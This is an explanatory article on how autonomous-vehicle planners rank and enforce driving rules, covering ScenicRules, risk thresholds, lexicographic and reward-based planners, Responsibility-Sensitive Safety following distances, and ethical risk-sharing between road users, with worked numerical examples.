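The *ScenicRules* benchmark includes a worked-out set of rules that anyone can download. It has far fewer than 200 rules, but Chang and colleagues describe it as the most extensive collection of formalised driving rules so far. The numbers below are labels and do not show priority.

| No. | Rule | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collisions with vulnerable road users | Hit no pedestrian, cyclist or similar person |
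| 2 | Collisions with vehicles | Hit no other vehicle |
| 3 | Drivable area | Keep its whole outline on drivable ground |
| 4 | Correct side | Stay on the correct side of the road |
| 5 | Time to collision, vulnerable road users | Keep enough time in hand in case the person suddenly stops |
| 6 | Acknowledgement | Slow down enough when approaching a vulnerable road user too fast and too closely |
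| 7 | Time to collision, vehicles | Keep enough time in hand if both vehicles hold their velocities |
| 8–9 | Clearance from vulnerable road users | Keep a minimum distance from people off the road (8) and on it (9) |
| 10–12 | Clearance from vehicles | Keep a minimum distance in front (10), on the left (11) and on the right (12) |
| 13 | Speed limit | Stay below the posted limit |
| 14 | Lane keeping | Stay inside the current lane |
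| 15 | Lane centring | Stay close to the middle of the lane |
| 16 | Progress | Reach the target region |
| 17–19 | Comfort | Keep jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), forward acceleration and sideways acceleration low |

Two of the violation scores show how much depends on details. The one for the drivable area is

score = maximum over time of (A + d²)

where A is the area of the car's outline that lies outside the drivable area, in square metres, and d is the distance between the car and that area, in metres. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 9 square metres. With half of it on the verge, A is 4.5 and d is 0, so the score is 4.5. If the whole car is off the road and 3 metres from the edge, the score is 9 + 9 = 18. Chang and colleagues added the distance term because the area alone would stay at 9 however far the car went on into a field.

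For the speed limit, the score is

score = (max(0, highest speed − limit))²

With a limit of 14 m/s (about 31 mph), a car that drives 2 m/s too fast for ten minutes scores 4. A car that goes 3 m/s too fast for one second to clear a junction scores 9, so it ranks as worse. Counting seconds above the limit, as in the nuTonomy example, is also a reasonable way to apply the speed limit, but it gives the cars scores of 600 and 1, so the first car ranks as worse.

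The same choice arises with clearance from vehicles. The default score counts only the worst breach, so many small intrusions score better than one large one, while an alternative adds up all the breaches. Chang and colleagues tested several alternative definitions against recorded human preferences between pairs of trajectories. Their baseline ranking matches the human preference in about four out of five pairs. Adding up the clearance breaches changed which trajectory the rulebook ranked higher in 6 pairs. Testing only the car's centre point against the correct-side rule, instead of its whole outline, changed the result in 69. A company could therefore keep its published ranking and change the car's behaviour considerably by rewriting a score.

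Ranking 19 rules one by one is hopeless, since there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders, counting those that leave some pairs open. Chang and colleagues put the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, so that every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. Inside a group, the rules can have equal rank, or those about vulnerable road users can come first. Their baseline, from the top, is:

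1. Safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users.
2. Road compliance, which covers respect for the structure of the road.
3. Safety-enhancing rules, whose breach may not be an immediate danger but which make traffic safer and smoother.
4. Social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others.
5. Precautionary measures against foreseeable future risks.

Progress and passenger comfort come below all of these. If each group has its own rank, only 5,040 possible orderings remain, and people can debate most of them in plain words.

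Chang and colleagues call this order a reference and expect users to change it. An ambulance on duty may put progress above road compliance and drive against traffic. At a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses people, predictability might move to the top. A car with weak brakes should give distance more weight. These adjustments are sensible, but the ranking doesn't specify who or what decides that the context has changed. A planner that wrongly detects dense traffic would apply the wrong order, even if it followed that order without error.

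The benchmark also gives each drive a single score, called the error value. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all broken rules. For example, if one rule ranks first, another ranks second and two tie for last, their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules has an error value of 9.

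Powers of two make a weighted sum behave like a ranking. If 19 rules are ranked in a single line, the top rule weighs 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and the other 18 add up to 262,143, so breaking the top rule alone is worse than breaking all the rest. This works only because each rule counts as either broken or kept, which means that nudging a cyclist at walking pace adds as much to the sum as running one over at 40 mph. The sum also ranks rules that the rulebook does not rank against each other. If one such rule has three rules below it and another has none, their weights are 8 and 1, although nobody decided that the first matters more. The sum is a reasonable way to count failures in simulation, but a planner should not use it to decide how to drive.

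These papers draw a rulebook as a graph with arrows between rules, but the direction of the arrows varies. Censi and colleagues point each arrow at the more important rule, Chang and colleagues point it at the less important one, and Xiao and colleagues describe it both ways within one paragraph. An engineer who copies a graph from one convention into software that assumes the other will reverse the ranking, putting comfort at the top and pedestrians at the bottom. The symbol "<" is also easy to misread, because "a < b" means that a is less important than b when they are rules, but better than b when they are outcomes.

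### A one-in-a-billion gain against an hour's delay

The main objection to ranked rules, as to a literal "life first" law, is that they give even a tiny risk absolute priority. Suppose avoiding injury is the top rule and its score is the probability of injury. One route has a probability of 1,000 in a billion, and another has 999 in a billion but takes an hour longer. Under a strict ranking, the vehicle takes the slower route. Applied consistently, that policy adds a billion hours of travel, about 114,000 years, for each injury it prevents. Under a weighted sum with any sensible weight, the vehicle would take the faster route.

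Two real paths almost never have exactly the same probability of injury, so the top rule would settle nearly every comparison and the rules below it would rarely apply. The difference between the two probabilities would often be smaller than the error in the car's own predictions, so the car would often be choosing a path based on noise.

The objection is weaker when the rulebook is used to judge completed drives. Most drives involve no collision, so they tie at zero on the collision rules, and the lower rules determine their ranking. But some scores rarely tie. The lane-centring score adds up the car's distance from the centre line at every moment, and progress ranks below it in the baseline. Under a strict ranking, a drive that stays a millimetre closer to the centre line therefore ranks above one that reaches the destination.

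The best-developed reply is a threshold. In Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks, each rule gets a risk measure ρ, which turns the uncertain violation score into a single number, and a threshold γ for how much risk is acceptable. The ranking then compares only the excess:

excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

All paths below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. With a threshold of one in a million, both routes above have an excess of zero, so the car takes the faster one.

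Her worked example shows how much the choice of ρ and γ matters. A car is driving at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone may step into the road by accident, and others may cross on purpose if they see the car slow down. The collision score is the square of the impact speed. The rules rank avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them.

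| Path | Probability of a collision | Score if it happens | Average score | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently is more dangerous than keeping going, because it encourages people to cross and the car then hits them at almost the same speed. If the designer tolerates a collision probability of 0.001, keeping going is best, since it breaks no other rule. Under any stricter limit, the car must either stop or move over, depending on whether the designer allows it to deviate from its lane by one metre. Gentle slowing can even be the best choice if the designer looks only at the worst case, accepts a score of up to 175 and allows a deviation of less than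 a metre. But a score of 175 means an impact at about 30 mph, so that threshold is indefensible even though it is formally correct.

The risk measure matters as much as the number. A designer who tolerates a given probability of a bad outcome is using value at risk, which at the 99 percent level is the smallest score that the path stays within 99 percent of the time. It is zero for both keeping going and slowing gently, since each avoids a collision at least 99 percent of the time. Conditional value at risk is roughly the average score in the worst 1 percent of cases. It is 22.5 for keeping going and 175 for slowing gently. Conditional value at risk seems clearly better for a rule about injuring people, because it accounts for how bad the rare cases are.

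Small tolerances also add up. The 0.001 in the example is illustrative, but at that threshold a fleet that gave 500,000 rides a week and met one such group on each ride would hit 500 people a week. Limiting that to one person a year would take a threshold of about one in 26 million per encounter. Probably no prediction software can estimate a distracted pedestrian's behaviour that precisely.

Thresholds also create the opposite problem from the one they solve. As Wongpiromsarn notes, once a rule's risk is below its threshold, the ranking gives no credit for reducing it further. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, one path has an injury risk of 0.9 in a million, and another has a risk of 0.1 in a million but takes half a second longer. The car takes the riskier path because it is faster, whereas a weighted sum would have weighed the extra risk against the delay. Taking the safer path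 would add an average of 625,000 seconds of delay, about a week, for each injury prevented, which is surely worthwhile.

Another option is to make the scores coarser. An engineer can round the injury probability to bands, say by factors of ten, so that risks of 1,000 and 999 in a billion usually count as equal. If the edge of a band falls between them, though, a difference of one in a billion still outweighs an hour's delay. Treating any two risks as equal when they differ by less than some margin would remove the fixed edges, but the ranking could then form a circle. With a margin of one in a million, consider three paths with risks of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 in a million and delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The second beats the first because their risks count as equal and it is faster, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third on risk, so whichever path the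 planner picks, another one is better. Fixed bands avoid this because each path is scored without reference to the others.

A combination works better than any of these alone. The top rule can keep its threshold, and a merged rule lower down can weigh the remaining risk against delay. No amount of saved time then justifies more danger above the threshold, but below it the car will still accept a delay of a second or two for a meaningful gain in safety, though not for a gain of a billionth. The formalism allows this because the merged rule is just another rule. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that safety should be a hard limit that the system never crosses, but her own thresholds imply that the limit cannot be zero risk. Somebody still has to choose the threshold and the weight, which can change the car's behaviour as much as the order of the rules does.

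## Finding a path that respects the ranking

A rulebook only ranks paths, so the planner has to search an endless set of them and choose a good one about ten times a second. A car at 12 m/s covers 1.2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a slow answer may come too late to use. Fast methods all take some shortcut, and several of these weaken the ranking when a collision is unavoidable.

### Solving for one rule at a time

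In the direct method, the planner first finds the lowest violation score that any path can achieve on the top rule. Among the paths with that score, it then finds the lowest score on the next rule, and so on through the last rule.

In the simplified scooter case with a lorry in the oncoming lane, suppose the top rule scores impact speed and the last rule scores comfort. The first search finds that the lowest possible impact speed is 6 m/s, achieved by braking firmly. Every later search must keep the impact speed at 6 m/s, so the vehicle cannot brake more gently for comfort.

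With N rules, the direct method takes N searches. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) explain why this is still slow. Each search includes the results of all the earlier ones as extra constraints, and driving scores often jump instead of changing smoothly, so even one search takes a lot of computation.

Some planners therefore treat each rule as simply kept or broken. Three rules then give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and N rules give 2ᴺ. The planner checks whether any path achieves the best combination, and moves on to the next best if none does. In the worst case it checks all 2ᴺ combinations, which is 524,288 for the 19 rules of ScenicRules, or 128 if each of the seven groups counts as one rule. Ranking the rules doesn't itself require this many checks. A planner could instead check whether any path keeps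 the top rule, then whether any of those paths also keeps the next rule, and so on, dropping each rule that fails. This takes only N checks.

### A reward that preserves the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, avoid going through the combinations. They turn the ranking into a single reward, built so that a path with a better combination of kept rules always earns more:

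R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ], summed over the rules i = 1 to N

Rule 1 is the most important. The number ρᵢ, called robustness, is positive if the path follows rule i and negative if the path breaks it, and its size is the margin. The step function is 1 when ρᵢ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds a fixed amount for each rule the path follows, and that amount is multiplied by a for each place up the ranking. Summed over all the rules, the last term gives the average robustness, which is used to choose between paths that follow the same rules.

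Veer and colleagues prove that the reward preserves the ranking if a is greater than 2 and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. With three rules and a = 3, the fixed amounts are 27, 9 and 3. Keeping both lower rules adds 12, and the averages of two paths can differ by at most 3, so a path that breaks the top rule can't make up the 27 it loses. With a = 1.5, the amounts are 3.375, 2.25 and 1.5. The lower two add up to 3.75, so a path that keeps only those two can beat one that keeps only the top rule.

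The scooter case without the lorry shows how the formula works. The rules, from highest priority to lowest, are to avoid collisions, stay in lane and keep moving at 2 m/s or more. The robustness values are illustrative.

| Path | ρ₁ (collision) | ρ₂ (lane) | ρ₃ (moving) | Fixed amounts | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve into the empty lane | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 27 + 3 | 0.2 | 30.2 |
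| Brake to a halt in lane | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Keep speed in lane | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 9 + 3 | 0.3 | 12.3 |

The swerve scores much higher than the other paths, as it should. But if a lorry fills the other lane, the swerve also breaks the collision rule and its score drops to about 3. The highest-scoring path is then to keep speed and hit the rider at 12 m/s. Braking would halve the impact speed, but it breaks the rule about moving, and the severity of the collision affects the reward only through the small average term. None of the six scenarios that Veer and colleagues tested included an unavoidable collision, so this problem did not show up. Engineers who use the formula should split the collision rule into several rules by impact speed, with the most severe at the top.

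The planner then maximises the reward in two stages, because the reward has many local peaks where an optimiser can get stuck. The first stage searches a fixed set of manoeuvres. At each branching point the car can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² and steer left, straight or right, which gives six options. The planner holds each option for two time steps and branches five times, producing 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories. A graphics processor generates them all and picks the one with the highest reward in under 0.04 seconds.

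The second stage starts from that trajectory and adjusts its steering and acceleration in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the reward. These adjustments need a smooth function, so Veer and colleagues replace the abrupt step with a steep S-shaped curve. The car carries out the first action of the adjusted trajectory, then plans again. On a powerful desktop computer, planning took about 0.09 seconds on average in the road scenarios and up to about 0.13 seconds at junctions, hence the reported rate of 7 to 10 Hz.

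The smooth curve weakens the proof. With the steepness that Veer and colleagues use in their illustration, a path that satisfies the collision rule by only 0.01 earns 57 percent of the 27 points, and one that breaks it by 0.01 still earns 43 percent. The second path can then score higher overall by keeping both lower rules. The harm is limited because their collision rule includes a safety margin, a zone of 10 by 4 metres around each vehicle, so a slight breach means the vehicles are too close but not yet touching.

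### Relaxing rules from the bottom

Xiao and colleagues try different combinations of rules to relax, starting with the least important. In their example, collision avoidance ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit rank equally below it, and comfort ranks lowest. The controller first tries to keep every rule. If it can't, it relaxes comfort. If that isn't enough, it restores comfort and relaxes lane keeping and the speed limit. If that fails too, it relaxes all three. It relaxes collision avoidance only if all four attempts fail.

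The controller still penalises any breach of a relaxed rule. It adds the square of the relaxation to the quantity it minimises, with a larger weight for more important rules, which helps keep the breach small. Each attempt solves a small optimisation problem for every time step of the manoeuvre. Each problem usually takes less than a hundredth of a second, but 128 attempts could take more than a second even if each involved only one problem.

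This order also goes wrong in the lorry case. On the fifth attempt, the controller relaxes only collision avoidance and enforces comfort again. If the comfort rule limits braking to 2 m/s², the car hits the rider at 10.4 m/s instead of 6. Xiao and colleagues' algorithm stops there because it has found a solution, so it never considers the path with harder braking. Their own definition of a better path favours that one, since it compares the size of the breach when two paths break the same top rule. The direct method would choose the harder braking because it minimises the impact before it considers comfort.

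### What the 2026 planners improve

Halder and colleagues reintroduce severity without solving for each rule in turn. They sort violations of each rule into levels, so exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. They then pack all the levels into one whole number, giving each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left.

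The paper's example is a car behind a broken-down vehicle, with collision avoidance ranked first, progress second and lane keeping third. Collision has one level of violation and needs one binary digit, progress has six levels and needs three digits, and lane keeping has three levels and needs two. The total is therefore 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
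|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the vehicle and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass it without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Get furthest ahead without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The solver looks for the path with the lowest total, and ordering paths by their totals always matches the ranking of the levels. It tries random variations of steering and acceleration, moves towards the better ones and narrows the range each round, so it can handle scores that change abruptly. With a limited number of samples, it may still miss the best path. Rounding can also reverse the order of two paths that fall in the same level on a high-ranking rule, although using more levels reduced this error in 10,000 simple test problems. The example has only one level for collisions, so it treats a light touch and a fatal impact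 alike. With several levels based on impact speed, the same method would make the car brake for the fallen rider.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype of a planner that prioritizes fast computation. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary. The planner sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and adds a penalty for each breach, with weights that run from 100 million down to 1. It solves a single optimization problem ten times a second. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, and a time limit cut the longest from 5.74 seconds to 104 milliseconds. The planner also records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, which would help crash investigators.

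Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that, in exchange for this speed, the weights favour the ranking but do not guarantee it. The penalty is the square of the breach multiplied by the tier's weight, so tiny breaches add very little. A safety breach of 0.0001 adds a penalty of 100 million × 0.00000001 = 1, the same as a breach of 1 in the lowest tier.

In 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo's public driving data, the planner's average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human driving. But compliance with some of these rules fell, by 2.1 points for staying on the drivable surface and by 2.3 points for the speed limit. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including yielding at crosswalks, have no term in the planner, so the ranking cannot enforce them.

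Another problem is that a planner that runs out of time usually gives no indication of how good its plan is. Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 algorithm addresses this by dividing the possible plans into boxes and evaluating the plan at the centre of each. It needs a known limit on how quickly risk can change between similar plans. If the risk at the centre is 5 and can change by at most 2 within the box, no plan in the box has a risk below 3, so the algorithm can discard the box once it has found a plan with a risk of 2.5. Whenever it stops, it returns the best plan it has found, with a bound on how far that plan may be from optimal on each rule. If a rule has an acceptable threshold and some plans meet it, the algorithm only has to filter out the plans that don't, which saves work.

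### Checking a learned driver's output

A learned driving model doesn't search through a ranking, so a developer may add a separate check on the trajectory it produces. Waymo says its onboard validation layer does this.

Waymo's August 2026 post describes the layer as AI-based and independent, but the company's December 2025 post suggests that the layer shares some inputs with the driver. The foundation model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that model fails to recognise a person lying in the road, the driver may propose a path through them and the layer may approve it. How likely this is depends on what else the layer uses, which neither post explains.

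Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the check. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Several of Waymo's rivals are building such systems, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends take advantage of its long head start.

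Another approach is to correct the learned driving network before the car is in danger. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) leave the original network unchanged and train a second one to adjust its output. The second network adjusts the output only when the original seems to be heading for an unsafe state and the car can still return to a situation the original handles safely.

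Of 1,708 simulated scenarios, the original driver collided or left the road in 244. Selective correction repaired 117 of these but made 13 previously safe scenarios unsafe, so the total fell to 140. Retraining the whole network by reinforcement learning repaired slightly fewer and made 593 safe scenarios unsafe. Selective correction is the better of the two, but it cannot guarantee safety once the car can no longer recover. Its definition of safety also covers only avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area. In one scenario, the original driver slowed for a red light and a car hit it from the side. The correction avoided the crash by speeding up, but a full ranking would also have to consider the light.

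### When every candidate fails

A check that only approves or rejects has the same weakness as a hard constraint. In the lorry case it rejects every trajectory, but the car still has to do something. Neither of Waymo's two posts explains what happens then.

The research planners illustrate two possible fallbacks when there is no acceptable plan. In Halder and colleagues' design, if a plan that deliberately breaks a rule is rejected, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision, provided one exists. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner brakes gently when its solver fails, which happened in 0.58 percent of cycles when they set no time limit. Gentle braking is reasonable on an empty road, but in the lorry case, braking at 2 m/s² instead of 6 would triple the car's kinetic energy at impact.

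A better check would score every trajectory against the same ranked rules and, if none passes, choose the least harmful one. It would also need a stored emergency trajectory in case the learned driving model produces only bad ones.

### Wrong forecasts

All these methods evaluate a path using what other road users are about to do. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner has this information. Hajieghrary and colleagues assume that everyone keeps their present speed and direction, and their planner tracks only three other road users at a time.

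Suppose the scooter rider starts to wobble before falling. A constant-speed forecast has the rider continuing along the bike lane, so the car can keep its speed without breaking any rule, and the ranking has no conflict to resolve. By the time the rider is on the ground 15 metres ahead, the car is travelling at 12 m/s and can't stop in time. With the same reaction time and braking, it could have stopped from 10.7 m/s (24 mph), so slowing by just 1.3 m/s on detecting the wobble would have been enough. Planning again every tenth of a second corrects the forecast quickly, but the car has already covered some of the distance it needed for braking.

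Wongpiromsarn's risk thresholds help only if the forecast gets the odds roughly right. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the car slows down if the forecast gives a wobbling rider a 2 percent chance of falling, but keeps going if it puts the chance at one in a million. Her algorithm's bound measures how well the planner searched, taking the risk estimates as given. A developer therefore has to test the forecasts separately, by checking whether riders given a 2 percent chance of falling do fall about 2 percent of the time.

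## Speed, distance and the sharing of everyday risk

Planners protect people mostly by choosing a safe speed and distance well before anything goes wrong, for example by slowing down when a scooter rider starts to wobble. Li and Okhrin argue in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) that debates about rare crash dilemmas can obscure everyday choices, such as following distance and yielding to pedestrians, which together determine how safe the streets are.

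### The gap to the car in front

One formula for following distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with two cars in a single lane. In its worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_f. The rear car may accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate b_r, which is lower than b_f.

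- The front car, starting at speed v_f, travels v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops.
- During the response time the rear car, starting at speed v_r, travels v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, the rear car travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r).

The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' distances:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the cars' stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently. After their speeds match, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

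Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap must be 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres, which the rear car covers in about 1.7 seconds at 15 m/s. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different gaps.

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
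| None | 25.7 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

More cautious assumptions improve safety but reduce traffic flow. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane moving at 15 m/s carries about 1,790 cars an hour with gaps of 25.7 metres. It carries only 1,220 if every driver leaves enough room to stop even when the car in front stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. That seems right, because a company could otherwise shorten its gaps by 10 metres by assuming better brakes, an assumption that might be false on a wet road.

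### How RSS assigns blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. Under its five rules, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must be careful where they can't see, and must avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the lengthwise distance, as when one car follows another, the rear car must brake. If it was the sideways distance, as when the cars are side by side, each must stop moving towards the other. A car that fails to respond as required is responsible for the collision.

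Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows these rules and the assumptions about braking and acceleration hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for the lengthwise rules, using software that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

Right of way doesn't remove a driver's duties. A car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. The permission matters in heavy traffic, where a car that waits until it can change lanes without affecting anyone may never do so.

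### Blameless but dangerous

A car can be blameless under RSS and still fail to prevent harm. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 because a child has run into the road. If the rear car has left exactly 25.7 metres and responds only as well as RSS requires, it has 2.8 metres too little room to stop and hits the front car at 4.7 m/s (about 11 mph). Under RSS, the front car is responsible because it braked harder than the agreed maximum.

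The rules for pedestrians raise a more serious problem. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Their model also lets a car drive as though a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out. For a person standing in a residential road, it allows only half a metre of movement, which assumes that the person reacts within half a second and then stops. A small child may not do this.

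The RSS model can be made more cautious. It gives pedestrians priority on residential streets, and regulators could force cars to slow down near schools by raising the speed it assumes for hidden pedestrians there. But this caution depends on the chosen parameter values, because the blame rules work equally well with values that permit reckless driving. A priority order should therefore put preventing harm above avoiding fault. RSS is more useful as a minimum standard for spacing than as a definition of safe driving.

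### A child behind a parked van

Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the speed v from which a car can just stop within a distance d, with b now its own braking rate:

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time for a child who appears 10 metres ahead only if it is travelling at √(12.25 + 140) − 3.5 = 8.8 m/s (about 20 mph) or less. If the child may appear only 5 metres ahead, the limit falls to 5.6 m/s.

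A slightly higher speed makes the impact much harder, because the car travels farther before it starts to brake and has less distance left in which to slow down.

| Speed when the child appears 10 m ahead | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 8.8 m/s (20 mph) | 0 |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 5.5 m/s (12 mph) |
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | 9.4 m/s (21 mph) |
| 14 m/s (31 mph) | 12.4 m/s (28 mph) |

Driving past 100 metres of parked vehicles at 8.8 m/s instead of 12 m/s takes only about three seconds longer, which is a reasonable delay on a street where children play.

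Moving away from the parked vehicles also helps. With one more metre of clearance, a child running at 2.5 m/s takes another 0.4 seconds to reach the car's path, nearly as long as the car's reaction time. The extra clearance also lets the sensors see further behind the van.

No practical speed removes the danger. Even a slow car can hit someone, as the Waymo that struck a student in Santa Monica did, and a child can step out only two metres ahead. A developer therefore has to decide the closest sudden appearance the car should be able to handle. That decision should depend on how likely a child is to be there as well as on stopping distance, so it should differ between a school street in the afternoon and an industrial estate at midnight.

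### Between a cyclist and a truck

Some risk remains at any useful speed, and a car's position in the lane partly determines who bears it. If a car is passing a cyclist on its right while a truck drives alongside on its left, moving left lowers the risk to the cyclist but raises it for the car's passengers.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that calculates this trade-off. They define the risk R to a person as

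R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash records and is based on the probability of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, and it ignores age, gender and damage to property. A path's risk to each person is the highest value of p × H at any moment along it.

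The harm depends strongly on Δv, the change in a road user's speed during the collision. For a collision between A and B, with masses m_A and m_B:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × relative speed

If a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 12 m/s hits a cyclist moving the same way at 6 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed rises by 5.7 m/s and the car's falls by 0.26 m/s.

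The planner then scores each path on four principles:

- **Total risk:** J_B is the average risk to all N road users, (R₁ + … + R_N)/N.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk between every pair of road users.
- **The worst-off:** J_M = (H_max)^γ, where H_max is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and γ is at least 1.
- **Responsibility:** J_R is the sum of r_i × R_i, where r_i is between 0 and 1 and rises with a person's responsibility for the danger.

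The weighted sum is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The 2022 paper prints J_B again in the last term, which would cancel the first, but its explanation makes clear that J_R belongs there.

The following illustrative risks, in millionths, show how the principles can disagree.

| Path | Cyclist | Car passenger | Truck driver | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 12 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
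| Pass close to the truck | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Passing close to the cyclist creates less total risk, but passing close to the truck shares the risk more equally. With equal weight on both principles, passing close to the truck is the better choice, scoring 10.7 against 12.7, where lower is better.

The equality principle can also make people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a path gave all three people a risk of 12, so that the average risk was 12 and there was no inequality. If equality and total risk had equal weight, this path would score 12, better than the 12.7 for passing close to the cyclist, even though the cyclist gains nothing and the other two are in more danger. Giving equality half the weight of total risk fixes this case, with scores of 12 and 8.7, but the engineer has to know to check for it.

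The worst-off principle ignores probability, so it rewards passing slowly but not extra clearance, unless that clearance makes a collision impossible. The exponent γ brings harm down to the scale of the other risks, but it also makes the result very sensitive to changes in harm. When γ is 15, a harm of 0.4 scores about one in a million, and a harm of 0.5 scores 28 times as much.

Responsibility is the most contentious principle. Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will stop. They also assign some responsibility to drivers of heavy vehicles, and to drivers who had more room to avoid the danger. But a child who runs into the road has also broken a rule, and the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker, as the paper acknowledges.

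The responsibility formula also needs a correction. As printed, J_B divides by the number of road users but J_R does not. With three road users and an r of 0.5, a responsible person's risk would count as 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 in those two terms, so the planner would improve that part of its score by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would correct the formula.

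### A limit on acceptable risk

The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if no path below it is available. With a limit of 10 in a million, the car may pass close to the truck but not to the cyclist. With a limit of 5 in a million, it has to stay behind. Below the limit, the planner adds penalties for delay and discomfort to the risk score. If no acceptable path exists, it scores paths on risk alone, so it would still brake hard before an unavoidable collision.

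This is a sensible combination of a threshold and a weighted sum, much like the one that works best for ranked rules. But Geisslinger and colleagues leave both the threshold and the weights to public debate. They suggest starting from the safety of today's human drivers, though they expect people to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

They tested their ethical planner, which gave all the principles equal weight, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner kept the car's risk close to the selfish planner's and made the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, significantly lower.

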